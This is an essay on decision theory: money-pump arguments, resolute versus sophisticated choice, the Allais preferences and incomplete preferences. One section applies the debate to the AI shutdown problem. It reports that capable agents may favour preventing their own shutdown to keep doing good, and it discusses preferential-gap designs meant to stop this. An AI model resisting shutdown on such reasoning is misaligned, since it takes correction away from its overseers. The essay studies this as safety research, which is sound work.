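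The sum can be much larger than $20. Suppose a one-cent difference in price never changes the professor's preferences, however much the posts already cost. The dean can then add earlier offers, each costing one cent more than the one after it, until the first offer costs over $1 million, and the professor accepts it. Some philosophers have continued to treat foresight as a sufficient answer to money pumps, and Gustafsson (2024) restated the case against this view in *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*.

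The pumps catch different choosers:

| Pump | Myopic | Naive | Sophisticated | Resolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | pays for A | may pay for A | gets C | doesn't pay |
| Repeated offers | pays for A | may pay for A | pays for A | doesn't pay |
| Upfront | gets C | gets B or C | pays for A | doesn't pay |

The myopic professor does well in the Upfront Money Pump. He sees no point in paying for what he has, refuses B because he prefers A, and then accepts C. The resolute professor has no best plan, but he can use Gustafsson's rule to pick a plan that leads to A, B or C and then stick to it. Gustafsson grants that this would defeat the pumps but objects to resolute choice itself.

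A more cautious professor might refuse to take any step that could lead to something he would never choose from the full list of outcomes. Under this policy, called self-regulation, he would not pay the dean $20 upfront. Gustafsson thinks the argument for paying still applies to this professor, but he also describes a pump that the policy can't block. Suppose a lottery will give the professor A, B or C with equal chances. Whichever he gets, the dean will offer to exchange it for the post he prefers to it, for $40. If he still prefers that post after the $40 fee, he will accept, and will again have equal chances of the three posts but $40 less. Before the draw, the dean offers not to propose any exchange if the professor pays him $20. Every course the professor expects to follow now leads to something he would never choose from the full list, so self-regulation can't help him, and he pays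 the $20.

Gustafsson later published in the journal *Mind* what he calls a universal money pump, designed to work against myopic, naive and sophisticated choosers alike. But *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that such arguments assume an agent's earlier choices have no influence on its later ones. Resolute agents don't fit that assumption.

Intransitive indifference can lead to cyclic preferences. Suppose someone can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three, but can tell three from one and prefers three. If she cares only about taste and money, charging one cent for each extra lump breaks the ties. She then prefers one lump for free to two lumps for one cent, two lumps for one cent to three lumps for two cents, and three lumps for two cents to one lump for free. These preferences form a cycle, and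 the Upfront Money Pump works against them.

### A pump for the Allais preferences

The binding order at the urn relies on the agent strictly preferring B, the 10/11 chance of $5 million, to A, the sure million. An agent with the Allais preferences could be indifferent between the two and might then stick to its plan without paying. Gustafsson's pump for the Allais preferences also works against such an agent, because it uses only the preferences for gamble 1 over gamble 2 and for gamble 3 over gamble 4.

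Take the risk-weighted agent with *r*(*p*) = *p*² and the same three utilities as before. It holds a lottery ticket whose prize depends on a fair coin. Heads gives it gamble 4, an 11% chance of $1 million. Tails gives it gamble 2, the riskier gamble in the first Allais pair. It knows that an exploiter will make these offers:

1. Before the toss, the exploiter offers to go away for a fee of 0.001 in utility.
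2. If the agent refuses and the coin lands heads, the exploiter offers to exchange gamble 4 for gamble 3, for a fee of 0.002.
3. If the agent refuses and the coin lands tails, the exploiter offers to exchange gamble 2 for gamble 1, also for 0.002.

A fee lowers the utility of every outcome by the same amount, so it lowers the value of the whole prospect by that amount too. The agent has five plans:

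| Plan | Risk-weighted utility | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the exploiter to go away | 0.30275 | 0.574 |
| Refuse every offer | 0.30375 | 0.575 |
| Trade on heads and on tails | 0.30175 | 0.573 |
| Trade on heads only | 0.3006 | 0.594 |
| Trade on tails only | 0.3074 | 0.554 |

If the agent refuses every offer, it has a 45% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 5% chance of $5 million. That plan is worth 0.55² × 1 + 0.05² × 0.5 = 0.30375. If it trades only on tails, it has a 44.5% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of $1 million less the fee and a 5.5% chance of the full $1 million. That plan is worth 0.555² × 0.998 + 0.055² × 0.002, or about 0.3074. The second plan gives up any chance of $5 million, but it has the lowest chance of nothing, which matters more to this agent.

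The sophisticated agent works backwards. On heads it would trade, because gamble 3 less the fee is worth 0.013 and gamble 4 only 0.0121. On tails it would also trade, because gamble 1 less the fee is worth 0.998 and gamble 2 only 0.9851. Refusing the first offer is therefore worth 0.30175 to the agent, and paying the exploiter is worth 0.30275, so it pays. Had it refused every offer, it would have kept the same lottery for free and been better off by 0.001, however the coin and the ticket turned out.

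The naive agent refuses to pay and plans to trade on tails only. When the coin lands heads, it trades anyway, so its prospect at the start is really worth 0.30175. The myopic agent does the same without a plan. Both lose more than the sophisticated agent. Their trades give them the same overall chances of the same prizes, less 0.002, but the loss is less obvious because they don't lose in every case. For example, if the coin lands heads and the ticket is number 95, the trade turns $1 million into $5 million.

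An earlier version of the argument, in Gustafsson's (2020) *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, stops at this point. It generalizes a case from Raiffa's 1968 book in which no one offers to leave the agent alone for an upfront fee. To show that trading on both sides is a mistake, Gustafsson assumes that one prospect is better than another if each of its outcomes can be paired with a worse, equally likely outcome of the other. Defenders of the Allais preferences can hardly object to this assumption, since Buchak, who is one of them, accepts a stronger principle. Adding the upfront fee makes the loss harder to explain away, because the agent then loses in every case.

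The resolute agent refuses to pay, trades on tails and keeps gamble 4 on heads. This plan matches its later preference on tails, but on heads it turns down a trade that it would value at 0.0009 more than what it holds. At the start, the plan is worth about 0.0037 more to the agent than refusing every offer, so the agent is better off for having met the exploiter. The exploiter can also benefit, because on tails it exchanges a sure million for a gamble with a higher average payout.

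An expected utility maximizer with the same utilities would follow the opposite plan and trade on heads only. It would also gain from the offers, and it would never have to act against a later preference.

### Why the resolute agent escapes

The resolute agent avoids the money pump even if these numbers change. A state specifies the result of every chance event in a decision tree, such as how the coin lands and which ticket comes up. The state and the plan together determine the outcome. One plan dominates another if its outcome is at least as good in every state and better in some state with positive probability. A ranking of plans respects dominance if it always places the dominating plan above the dominated one.

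Suppose an agent foresees the whole of a finite decision tree, ranks its plans by a rule that respects dominance, adopts a plan that no other outranks, and carries it out. Then no available plan dominates the one it follows.

To prove this, let P be the plan the agent follows, and suppose that another available plan Q dominates P. Because the ranking respects dominance, Q ranks above P. But the agent adopted P because no available plan ranks above it, so no such Q exists.

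The result rules out money pumps because refusing every offer is one of the plans available to the agent. An agent that pays for what it could have kept for free gets a worse outcome in every state than if it had refused, so it has followed a dominated plan. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) likewise treats money pumps and paying to avoid information as dominated strategies, and concludes that a dynamically consistent decision maker can depart from expected utility without choosing such a strategy.

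Risk-weighted utility respects dominance as long as *r* always rises with the probability, as *p*² does. Improving the outcome in one state raises the probability of doing at least that well and lowers no other such probability, so the plan's value must go up. The proof also works for stronger tests than state-by-state dominance, because it requires only that the ranking respect dominance, however "dominates" is defined. A resolute risk-weighted agent will therefore also avoid the plan of trading on both heads and tails, which offers the same chances as refusing every offer, less a fee.

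The agent doesn't turn down dominating options later on either. Suppose its plan has a positive probability of reaching a node where another way of continuing would be at least as good in every remaining state and better in one. Substituting that continuation would give a new plan that dominated the original, which the result rules out. On heads, the resolute agent refuses a trade that it would prefer, but the trade doesn't dominate refusing, because with ticket 100 the agent would have lost a million dollars.

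The result also explains why Gustafsson could not find a strict money pump for continuity. The patient in Hammond's example, who ranks treatments by the chance of a cure and uses pain relief to break ties, violates continuity but not independence. She can carry out her best plan without ever acting against a later preference, and her ranking respects dominance. Gustafsson shows that an agent with preferences like hers will pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small chance of what it values most. An exploiter gives up almost nothing for that money, but it must still provide the small chance. Gustafsson thinks it is also irrational to be this close to exploitable, though he admits that this principle is less certain than the ban on paying for nothing.

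### What the result requires

The proof doesn't use independence. The result doesn't extend to naive agents, who abandon their plans, or to sophisticated agents, for whom the best plan they would carry out may be dominated. So the fact that risk-weighted agents can be pumped supports independence only if something is wrong with carrying out the plan or the agent can't do it. The proof assumes that the agent can. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* treats psychological feasibility as the fundamental problem with resolute choice.

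The agent must also know about the offers in advance. Suppose the risk-weighted agent holds the same lottery ticket but gets an unexpected offer after the toss. It has no plan to stick to, and if it treats the offer as a new problem, it will trade whether the coin lands heads or tails. Gustafsson would not call this agent irrational for that, since an exploiter who knows more than its victim can profit from anyone. Machina's rule, which judges the trade by its effect on the original lottery, might still protect the agent. Under that rule, it refuses on heads, because the trade lowers the lottery's value from 0.30375 to 0.3006, and accepts on tails, because the trade raises the value to 0.3074. But to make these comparisons, the agent has to guess what the exploiter would have offered if the coin had landed the other way.

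The proof also requires a best plan. With cyclic preferences, the professor prefers another result to each one he can aim for, so the proof doesn't apply to him. He can avoid the pump by using a further rule, such as Gustafsson's, to eliminate A−, and then following one of the remaining plans. But this leaves him with no reason to aim for A rather than B or C.

An infinite tree can also leave an agent without a best plan, even if nothing is wrong with its preferences. Suppose an exploiter offers an endless series of trades, each of which gives the agent more money. The agent can stop at any point and keep what it has received, but if it never stops, it must return everything and pay a penalty. Stopping one trade later is always better, but accepting every trade is the worst plan.

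Some critics use this case to argue that money-pump arguments prove too much. Anyone who prefers more money to less seems to have good reason to accept each trade, and so to end up paying for nothing. Gustafsson replies that rationality can't require the agent to accept every trade. If it did, an agent with foresight would see at the start that it would lose, and would refuse the first offer. He suggests that the agent should make no trades, because any later stopping point would be arbitrary. A resolute agent could instead pick a number of trades and stop there, which would leave it richer, though it would have to accept that a larger number would have been better still.

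### Incomplete preferences

The pumps for completeness use a different weakness. Suppose a donor has a grant that will teach two people to read (A), and has no view on whether it would be better to help two people reach the age of sixty (B). Making either option cost a dollar more wouldn't lead the donor to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson calls this a preferential gap.

Someone offers to exchange a donor's A for B, and then B for A less a dollar. The donor doesn't prefer A to B, so may accept the first offer, and doesn't prefer B to A less a dollar, so may accept the second. A donor who accepts both loses a dollar and gains nothing. But the scheme doesn't reliably make money, because nothing compels the donor to accept both offers, and a donor who stops at B has only exchanged one good cause for another.

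Gustafsson argues that the first exchange is a mistake even if the donor then stops at B. A donor who accepts both offers has paid for nothing, which is irrational, so at least one of the two choices must be irrational. It can't be the second, since A was no longer available and the donor didn't prefer B to what it was offered. So the first choice must be irrational, and whether it is can't depend on what the donor does afterwards. The donor should therefore avoid a step that might lead to something worse than what it already has and can't lead to anything it prefers.

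This precaution defeats the simple scheme, but it exposes the donor to a more elaborate one. The donor has the grant for A and will receive up to four offers, with acceptance of any of them ending the matter:

1. Pay $1 and keep A.
2. Pay $2 and keep A.
3. Exchange A for B.
4. Exchange A for B less $1.

A donor who refuses all four offers keeps A for free. At the fourth offer, the donor has no preference and might accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer might therefore lead to B less $1, which is worse than B, and couldn't lead to anything the donor prefers to B, so the cautious donor would accept the third offer. At the second offer, the donor might then choose either A less $2 or B. Refusing the first offer might therefore lead to A less $2, which is worse than A less $1, and couldn't lead to anything the donor prefers to A less $1, so the cautious donor accepts the first offer and pays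 $1.

The obvious reply is that the donor could refuse all four offers, or wait for the third and take B. Neither course goes against any of the donor's preferences, and it seems odd to pay a dollar for protection against one's own later choices when nothing makes those choices tempting. Gustafsson answers that his argument for precaution doesn't depend on what the donor expects, so it applies even to a donor who is certain of breaking later ties in the right way. To resist the argument, the donor must hold that taking B less $1 at the last offer would be irrational after refusing B, which violates separability.

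### Does a past refusal give the donor a reason?

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley defends a policy that violates separability in this way. An agent following it never chooses an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. A donor who has refused to pay $1 will then refuse to pay $2, and a donor who has refused B won't take B less $1. The donor ends up with either A or B and pays nothing. Thornley stresses that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions that may be false.

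On the Effective Altruism Forum, Gustafsson replied that the policy is a form of resolute choice that he had already criticized as the Conservative Approach. An agent that takes this approach follows its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. The two differ slightly, since the policy requires the agent to remember the options it refused and the Conservative Approach requires it to remember its plan, but they lead to the same choices in the donor's case.

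The objection, which Gustafsson credits to John Broome and others, is that the donor has no reason at the last offer to rule out B less $1. The donor's only reason for not planning to get it was that B itself was available and better, and B is now gone. The donor can remember refusing B, but Gustafsson thinks this should no longer matter to the donor. He adds that avoiding pumps can't by itself justify the policy, because an agent can also avoid them by completing its preferences.

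Gustafsson counts an agent's preferences as complete if the agent would rank any two options once it compared them. The agent need not compare every pair in advance, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without having stored all the sums. But the donor may have compared reading lessons with long life at length and still have no view.

Gustafsson's objection is stronger against the claim that the donor must refuse B less $1 than against the claim that it may. Refusing doesn't go against any preference the donor has at the time, and Gustafsson accepts that the Conservative Approach conflicts with separability only if someone makes it a requirement of rationality. Following the approach as a habit is enough to save the donor's money. Refusing is also easier to defend than the choice the resolute agent with Allais preferences makes on heads, when it turns down something it would rather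 have.

A habit doesn't answer the whole argument, though. A donor without it might refuse B and then take B less $1, paying a dollar for nothing. If the policy is optional, each choice was permissible, but the result seems irrational. Gustafsson argues that the irrationality can't lie only in the sequence, because people can't choose a sequence all at once, so a requirement that never rules out any particular choice can't guide them. Someone who accepts that paying for nothing is irrational must therefore say which choice was the mistake. The defender of the policy has to say that it was taking B less $1, because the donor had already refused B.

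### Gaps in the preferences of AI systems

Thornley is concerned with artificial agents, and much of this exchange took place among AI safety researchers. He points out that these researchers often use money pumps to predict that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy the axioms, whereas other writers usually conclude that rationality requires this. An engineer who wants to know whether a capable agent could have incomplete preferences may care only whether it can reliably follow the policy. Gustafsson replied that he didn't see why separability should be less plausible for artificial agents than for others.

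The question matters in practice because of the shutdown problem, the problem of designing a useful AI system that will let people turn it off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the assumptions of a 2024 argument by Thornley, including transitive preferences and choice by backward induction. Under these assumptions, an agent acts on its preferences between the lotteries its actions lead to, and many agents would favour preventing shutdown because they expect to do more good by staying on. Thornley proposes giving the agent a preferential gap between being turned off and continuing to run. If the agent were merely indifferent, any small benefit from staying on would make it prefer to stay on.

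John Wentworth and David Lorell objected that agents with such gaps will follow dominated strategies. Sami Petersen set out to refute this in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* with a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each node, the agent considers the remaining plans that its preferences allow, and rejects any that was worse than another such plan at an earlier point. The rule never requires the agent to choose against a preference, and matters only when the agent's preferences allow more than one plan.

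Petersen proves that an agent using this rule never ends up with something worse than another option it could have had from the start, provided its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. The result holds for a naive agent when outcomes are certain, and also when they depend on chance, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. It holds for a sophisticated agent even without that restriction. It holds for a resolute agent because such an agent never carries out a plan that it ranked below another at the start. Petersen represents incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions and takes expected values under each, so these agents respect independence. The proofs therefore don't cover a naive or sophisticated agent with the Allais preferences.

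Comparing whole plans also works better than remembering refused options when chance is involved. Suppose an agent turns down $100 in favour of a coin toss. Heads pays $300, and tails lets the agent choose between $50 and a watch that it can't compare with either $50 or $100. If the coin lands tails, Thornley's policy, taken literally, forbids taking the $50 because it is worse than the $100 the agent refused. But tossing the coin and taking $50 on tails may have been a good plan, and Petersen's rule allows it.

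Chance also makes it less clear which plans an agent with gaps in its preferences should avoid. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two sealed envelopes contains A and which contains B, and a dollar is added to the left one. The agent may not prefer the left envelope in either state, since it is comparing A plus a dollar with B in one and B plus a dollar with A in the other. But the left envelope offers the same chances of A and B as the right one, plus a dollar. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that rationality requires the agent to prefer it. If so, an agent with gaps must do more than avoid plans that are worse state by state. Petersen's agent passes this stricter test if the extra dollar adds value under each of its utility functions, because the left envelope then has the higher expected value under all of them.

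Another worry, which Petersen calls the trammelling concern, is that an agent following the rule will gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete, and so lose the feature that was supposed to make it safe to turn off. In a section written with Eric Chen, he compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally have chosen the water. New options that the agent had not anticipated may make its preferences more complete in practice, but Petersen proves that the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far this can go.

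A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule just moves all the trammelling to the first moment, when the agent eliminates plans. The donor's case shows why this could matter. A donor who exchanges A for B must then refuse to exchange B for A less a dollar, despite having no preference between those two options. Likewise, an agent that passes up a chance to be turned off at no loss to itself must later refuse a chance that involves a slight loss, and anyone who saw only the second choice would conclude that the agent preferred to stay on.

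## Why keep to a plan one would not now choose?

A resolute agent avoids money pumps by carrying out its plan, but this helps little if carrying out the plan is irrational. In Raiffa's urn, when an orange ball pays $1 million, the risk-weighted agent plans at 8:55 to take A, the sure million. At 9:05, holding a white ball, it values A at 1 and B at about 1.24. It needs a reason to take A anyway, and McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier each tried to give one.

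### McClennen's argument from coordination

Philosophers often describe such an agent as having an earlier self, which plans, and a later self, which acts. McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, compares the two to people who could benefit from cooperating. He argues that an agent that accepts separability cannot coordinate with its later self, and can only predict what that self will choose and adjust to it. The agent therefore either gives up the plan it ranks highest or uses resources to bind itself, and binding itself also loses it some flexibility.

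McClennen uses John Rawls's distinction between maxims and practices to explain what coordination would require. A maxim sums up what has usually worked, so people may ignore it when something else would work better in a particular case. A practice settles in advance which choices are appropriate, and people who take part in it give up the right to decide case by case. A resolute agent treats its plan like a practice, while an agent that accepts separability treats it like a maxim.

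The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent should judge a way of choosing by its consequences.
2. An agent that accepts separability must either settle for less than its best plan or pay to bind itself.
3. A resolute agent carries out its best plan and pays nothing.
4. The later self also values what the agent would otherwise have lost or spent.
5. So both selves have reason to favour resolute choice.

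The fourth step matters most, because without it the argument would give the later self no reason to cooperate. The philosopher Adrian Piper writes in *McClennen on Resolute Choice* that McClennen wants a plan the agent can defend both when planning and when acting.

Whether the later self gains depends on what a sophisticated agent would have done in the same tree. Suppose a clerk at the urn sells binding orders for A at a price of 0.01 in utility. The sophisticated agent buys one, so after a white ball it has the million less the fee. The resolute agent has the whole million. Gustafsson's pump for the Allais preferences gives a similar result. There the sophisticated agent pays 0.001 upfront and keeps its lottery ticket, while the resolute agent trades only on tails, for 0.002. The table shows how the later self would value each position:

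| Later node | Resolute agent | Sophisticated agent |
|---|---|---|
| White ball, no orders on sale | 1 (A) | 1.24 (B) |
| White ball, orders on sale | 1 (A) | 0.99 (A less the fee) |
| Pump, heads | 0.0121 (gamble 4) | 0.0111 (gamble 4 less the fee) |
| Pump, tails | 0.998 (gamble 1 less the fee) | 0.9841 (gamble 2 less the fee) |

McClennen's argument requires that the later self be better off with a resolute agent's history. This holds when the sophisticated agent would have paid to protect itself. When no orders are on sale, however, resolute choice is better only by the agent's valuation at the start. The later self loses 0.24 by its own valuation, so the agent cannot defend the plan to take A at both times.

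If the later self went on valuing A and B as parts of the original gamble, as Machina recommends, it would prefer A. The two selves would then never disagree, so they would need no argument for cooperating.

Even when orders are on sale, the table compares whole histories, but the later self is not choosing between whole histories. It has already saved the fee, and it can still take B, worth 1.24. A defender of McClennen will answer that an agent with foresight can't count on both saving the fee and taking B, because an agent that would take B at 9:05 would have foreseen this at 8:55 and bought the order. This is true, but it shows only that being disposed to take A made the agent better off. Gauthier tried to show that it is also rational to act on such a disposition.

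### Gauthier's argument from sincere commitment

Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) begins with two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Both do better harvesting together than alone. The second farmer will help next week only if he expects help in return a week later. The first farmer is about to retire to Florida, has no reputation to protect and doesn't care about his neighbour. Once his neighbour has helped him, helping in return would only make him worse off. He is also a poor liar, so he can get help only by sincerely assuring his neighbour that he will return it.

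Gauthier argues from the farmer's own interests:

1. The farmer's aim is that his life go as well as possible.
2. A way of deliberating is rational if using it serves that aim best, counting the actions it makes possible as well as those it selects.
3. The farmer can sincerely assure his neighbour of help only if he believes he will have sufficient reason to give it when the time comes.
4. If he always does whatever is best from that moment on, he knows he will have no such reason. He therefore can't give the assurance, and harvests alone.
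5. If he keeps assurances that benefit him, he can give this one, and he does better.
6. So it is rational for him to keep the assurance, even though he would do better still by breaking it once he has been helped.

The obvious objection is that returning help is still irrational, though being disposed to return it may benefit the farmer. A false belief can likewise make someone's life go better without becoming true. Gauthier rejects the comparison. Beliefs are judged by their truth, which doesn't depend on how people form them, but he denies that individual actions have any similar standard. He holds that an action is rational if a rational way of deliberating selects it. His opponents think actions do have an independent standard, which is how well they serve the agent's aim at the time.

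Gauthier doesn't think people should keep every commitment. Someone may sincerely promise to meet a friend tomorrow, come what may, having forgotten an important interview. To separate this case from the farmer's, Gauthier asks the agent to compare, when the time comes to act, how well things will go if it does the best it can within its commitment with how well they would have gone if it had never committed itself. If the first is at least as good, the agent should keep the commitment. Otherwise it should do whatever is now best.

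The farmer should therefore return the help, because he is better off than if he had harvested alone. The test also applies to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a scholar who is very good at discerning intentions will pay you $1 million if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin will make you ill for a day, and the scholar pays whether or not you drink it. Gauthier says you should drink, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither.

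At the urn, his test gives different verdicts for two agents with identical white balls if only one of them passed a clerk selling orders on the way in. If no orders are on sale, an agent without a plan would have been free to take B, worth 1.24. Keeping the plan means taking A, worth 1, so the agent should abandon the plan. Since it can foresee this at 8:55, it can't sincerely adopt the plan, and it is no better off than a sophisticated agent. If orders are on sale, an agent without a plan would have bought one and would now have 0.99. Keeping the plan is better than that, so the agent should take A.

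The farmer and the toxin drinker have already received something in return for their commitments. In the urn case with no clerk, the agent has gained nothing from the plan by 9:05. The plan didn't affect the draw, and an orange ball would have paid the same million without it.

A defender of resolute choice could apply Gauthier's test at 8:55 instead. The plan to take A would then pass, since it is worth 1 and having no plan is worth 0.9851. But the change would also seem to justify carrying out threats that have failed. Gauthier's example is a lane that two farmers maintain together. One threatens to let it fall into ruin if the other stops helping, although he would rather maintain it alone than lose it. If the threat was likely to work, making it was the best plan at the time. If it fails, carrying it out leaves him worse off than if he had never made it, so by Gauthier's test he should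 not carry it out. Gauthier noted that this result conflicted with his earlier defence of deterrence. Anyone who thinks the agent at the urn should keep its plan because it was a good one at 8:55 needs to explain why the farmer shouldn't let the lane fall into ruin.

Parfit (2001) objected that Gauthier's view gives too much weight to past benefits. Suppose a man would have died some time ago if he had not been disposed to ignore threats. Someone now threatens to blow him up unless he hands over a coconut. He is still better off than if he had never acquired the disposition, so Gauthier's view implies that he should refuse and die. Parfit accepted that the view has some appeal for promises, where people who have gained from being trustworthy may think they owe something in return. But the agent at the urn has made no promise to anyone, so it owes nothing in return.

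### Can success prove that a way of choosing is rational?

McClennen and Gauthier both infer the rationality of a way of choosing from how well it serves the agent. Verbeek's *Justifying Rational Choice* discusses this inference using a small decision tree without risk. An agent can take B at once or move on to a choice between A and C. It would choose A from all three, and it ranks B above C, but it chooses C when only A and C are left. If it plans to get A without foreseeing this later choice, it ends up with C. If it is sophisticated, it takes B, and if it is resolute, it gets A. Resolute choice serves the agent best, so it seems to be the rational way to choose.

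Verbeek thinks this conclusion is too quick. He discusses an objection by the philosopher David Velleman, who holds that we find the correct principle of rational choice by theoretical reasoning, as we would find out a fact. If people instead chose the principle for its results, that choice would itself have to follow some principle of rational choice, and the argument would assume what it was meant to establish. Verbeek himself thinks that success counts for something but is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that any of the three ways of choosing may be acceptable in the right circumstances.

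The urn example illustrates the circularity. When no orders are on sale, resolute choice does better by the agent's valuation at 8:55, but sophisticated choice does better by its valuation after a white ball. To say which succeeds better, one must first decide whether to measure success before or after the draw, and the two sides disagree about exactly that. The objection is weaker if the sophisticated agent buys an order, because it then ends up with less money than the resolute agent whichever ball it draws, and so does worse by both valuations.

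### The objection from the agent's own preference

At 9:05 the agent prefers B. If this is its preference all things considered, then taking A means choosing against its own judgment of what to do. Gustafsson makes this his main objection to resolute choice in *Money-Pump Arguments*. He defines final outcomes to include everything the agent cares about, so its preferences over prospects of those outcomes already take into account anything that could count in favour of A.

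The force of the objection depends on what a preference is. Nobody calls people irrational for getting up early when they would rather stay in bed, but they usually think getting up is better and merely feel like staying in bed. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson treat preference as a judgment that one option is more desirable or more worthy of choice than another. In that sense, these people prefer getting up. The resolute agent would have to judge B more worthy of choice and still take A, which looks more like weakness of will than strength. Isaac Levi, whom Verbeek lists among the supporters of sophisticated planning, likewise gives the agent no reason to stick to a plan it will not want to carry out.

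Gustafsson considers a reply close to McClennen's and Gauthier's arguments, that following the plan still gives the agent more than it would have had without one. With orders on sale, for example, it gets 1 instead of 0.99. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason to adopt the plan but is not a reason to follow it now. At 9:05 the alternative to A is B. The agent can no longer end up with the million less the fee, so doing better than that doesn't help it achieve its ends.

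Gustafsson and John Broome both deny that deciding on a plan itself gives the agent a reason to keep to it. If whatever made A the better plan at 8:55 still counts at 9:05, the agent has a reason to take A whether or not it made a decision. If it no longer counts, having decided can't replace it. Otherwise, people could give themselves reasons to do pointless things by deciding to do them. A promise is different because it gives another person a claim that the promiser can't cancel, whereas an agent can release itself from a decision.

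McClennen's best answer is that the reason to take A is that it belongs to the best plan for the whole tree, and that the resolution was never meant to be the reason. In a note that Piper quotes, McClennen allows that an agent may be guided by what it would have resolved to do if it had considered the matter beforehand, even if it resolved nothing. This avoids Broome's objection, but it means that the agent's actual commitment makes no difference. An agent that had slept until 9:05 would have as much reason to take A as one that had planned carefully, and the view becomes hard to tell apart from Machina's. Its defender must explain why the orange balls should still matter, without appealing to the value of keeping one's word to oneself.

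### Four accounts of how resoluteness works

Gustafsson argues that resolute choice seems plausible only until someone explains how it works. He describes four accounts, in addition to the Conservative Approach, which applies only when the agent doesn't prefer to deviate, and a proposal to make plan-keeping part of the outcomes.

**Acting against preference.** The agent at 9:05 prefers B and takes A anyway. This is the plainest account, and the objection from the agent's own preference applies to it directly. McClennen rejected it as a description of his view, writing in a note to *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (1988) that a rational agent never acts contrary to its preferences among the actions open to it at the time. The resolute agent does what it most prefers to do, although it would rank the outcomes differently if it considered them on their own. At the urn, this would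 mean that the agent values B above A as a prize but prefers the act of taking A. The agent then avoids acting against its preference only because it prefers taking A, which leads to the next account.

One answer is that adopting a plan changes the agent's preferences, so that it wants to carry the plan out. Rabinowicz reads McClennen this way in *Money Pump with Foresight*. He describes an agent with cyclic preferences that plans to accept two trades and refuse a third. At the start, it would accept the third trade if it were offered only that trade. By the time it has made the first two, its commitment to the plan has reversed that preference, so it can refuse the third without acting against its preferences.

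Gustafsson objects that if agents must change their preferences to avoid exploitation, their initial preferences still seem irrational, so money-pump arguments would succeed even though the agents avoid being exploited. He also thinks that revising one's preferences is an option missing from the original tree. If we add it, we can also stipulate that taking it lowers the agent's utility. Suppose revising its preferences would lower the utility of the agent at the urn by 0.012, and buying an order would lower it by 0.01. The agent will buy the order, just as a sophisticated agent would.

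A defender can reply to the first point that the agent keeps its attitude to risk. It still ranks gamble 1 above gamble 2 and gamble 3 above gamble 4, and it would still take B if someone offered the choice with no draw beforehand. Only its preference at one node of one tree has changed. McClennen suggested that such context-dependent preferences can be useful, and therefore rational. But this again means inferring rationality from success, which Verbeek and Velleman question.

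Rabinowicz replies to the charge that resolute choice adds an option. He argues that choosing a plan and following it would be a separate move at the start only if the agent settled everything in one decision, whereas a resolute agent can still deviate at each later node. This seems right about following a plan, but adopting one still affects the agent's later preferences, and Gustafsson can ask what happens when changing them requires a large sacrifice. The defender may say that making up one's mind usually requires none. That is enough to recommend resolute choice in most situations, but not to defeat Gustafsson's argument, which needs only one possible case of exploitation.

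One answer is that once the agent has adopted its plan, it can no longer deviate. At 9:05 it takes A because B is no longer open to it. Gustafsson finds this implausible as an account of ability. People who have made a plan still seem able to break it, even if they never do. And if adopting the plan did remove later choices, adopting it would be another option missing from the original tree, and we could again attach a cost to it.

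The best defence of this account is that binding oneself is sometimes clearly rational. In Gauthier's version of the toxin puzzle, you could spend the night strapped to a couch with a tube in your mouth and a timer set to release the toxin at eight. If this convinced the scholar, the million would be worth the discomfort. Gauthier argues that simply making up your mind is better, since you get the same money and a night's sleep. But the couch works because it leaves you no choice in the morning. If making up your mind also leaves you no choice, it is just an easier form of precommitment; otherwise, you still have to decide in the morning whether to drink.

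One answer is that the agent still prefers B to A but takes A because it also has a second-order preference, a preference about its preferences, for sticking to its plans. Gustafsson replies that expected utility theory is about an agent's overall preferences, and that if the desire to be steadfast outweighs the desire for B, the agent prefers overall to take A, whether or not one of those desires is called second-order.

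Second-order preferences can be real. A smoker may wish he didn't want cigarettes, and his ranking of smoking and not smoking may leave out that wish. But once the wish leads him to refuse a cigarette, it has become part of what he wants overall. The account is then best understood as saying that the agent cares about keeping its plans, so that A taken as planned is a different outcome from A taken without a plan. McClennen didn't want to rely on such a preference. Piper reports that he considered people who happen to value acting consistently with their earlier choices, and set them aside. She agrees that this defence would be ad hoc, because whether someone has such a taste is arbitrary.

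Of the four accounts, preference revision best fits what McClennen wrote, and it explains how an agent could take A willingly. However, it does not show that the change in preferences is rational when the agent has to act on it.

### Is planning for a white ball the same as having one?

The philosopher Brian Weatherson offers a different argument against the resolute agent that doesn't depend on exploitation. His Single Choice Principle applies to problems in which the agent has only one real choice. In such problems, if it is rational to decide in advance to do X on reaching a certain point, then X must be the rational thing to do on reaching it. The motivation is that asking beforehand what to do if *p* proves true raises the same question as learning *p* and then asking what to do.

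Raiffa's urn is such a problem, since the announcement at 8:55 binds nobody. The principle requires more of a resolute agent than planning to take A and then taking A, because it also constrains how the agent answers the first question. If the two questions are the same, the agent at 8:55 should imagine holding a white ball and ask what it would then be rational to do. In that situation the orange balls are gone, so what they would have paid can't affect the answer. The risk-weighted agent should therefore make the same plan whether an orange ball pays $1 million or nothing, but it plans to take A in the first case and B in the second. Weatherson argues that the principle leaves risk-weighted utility only one acceptable weighting function, *r*(*p*) = *p*, which turns the rule into expected utility.

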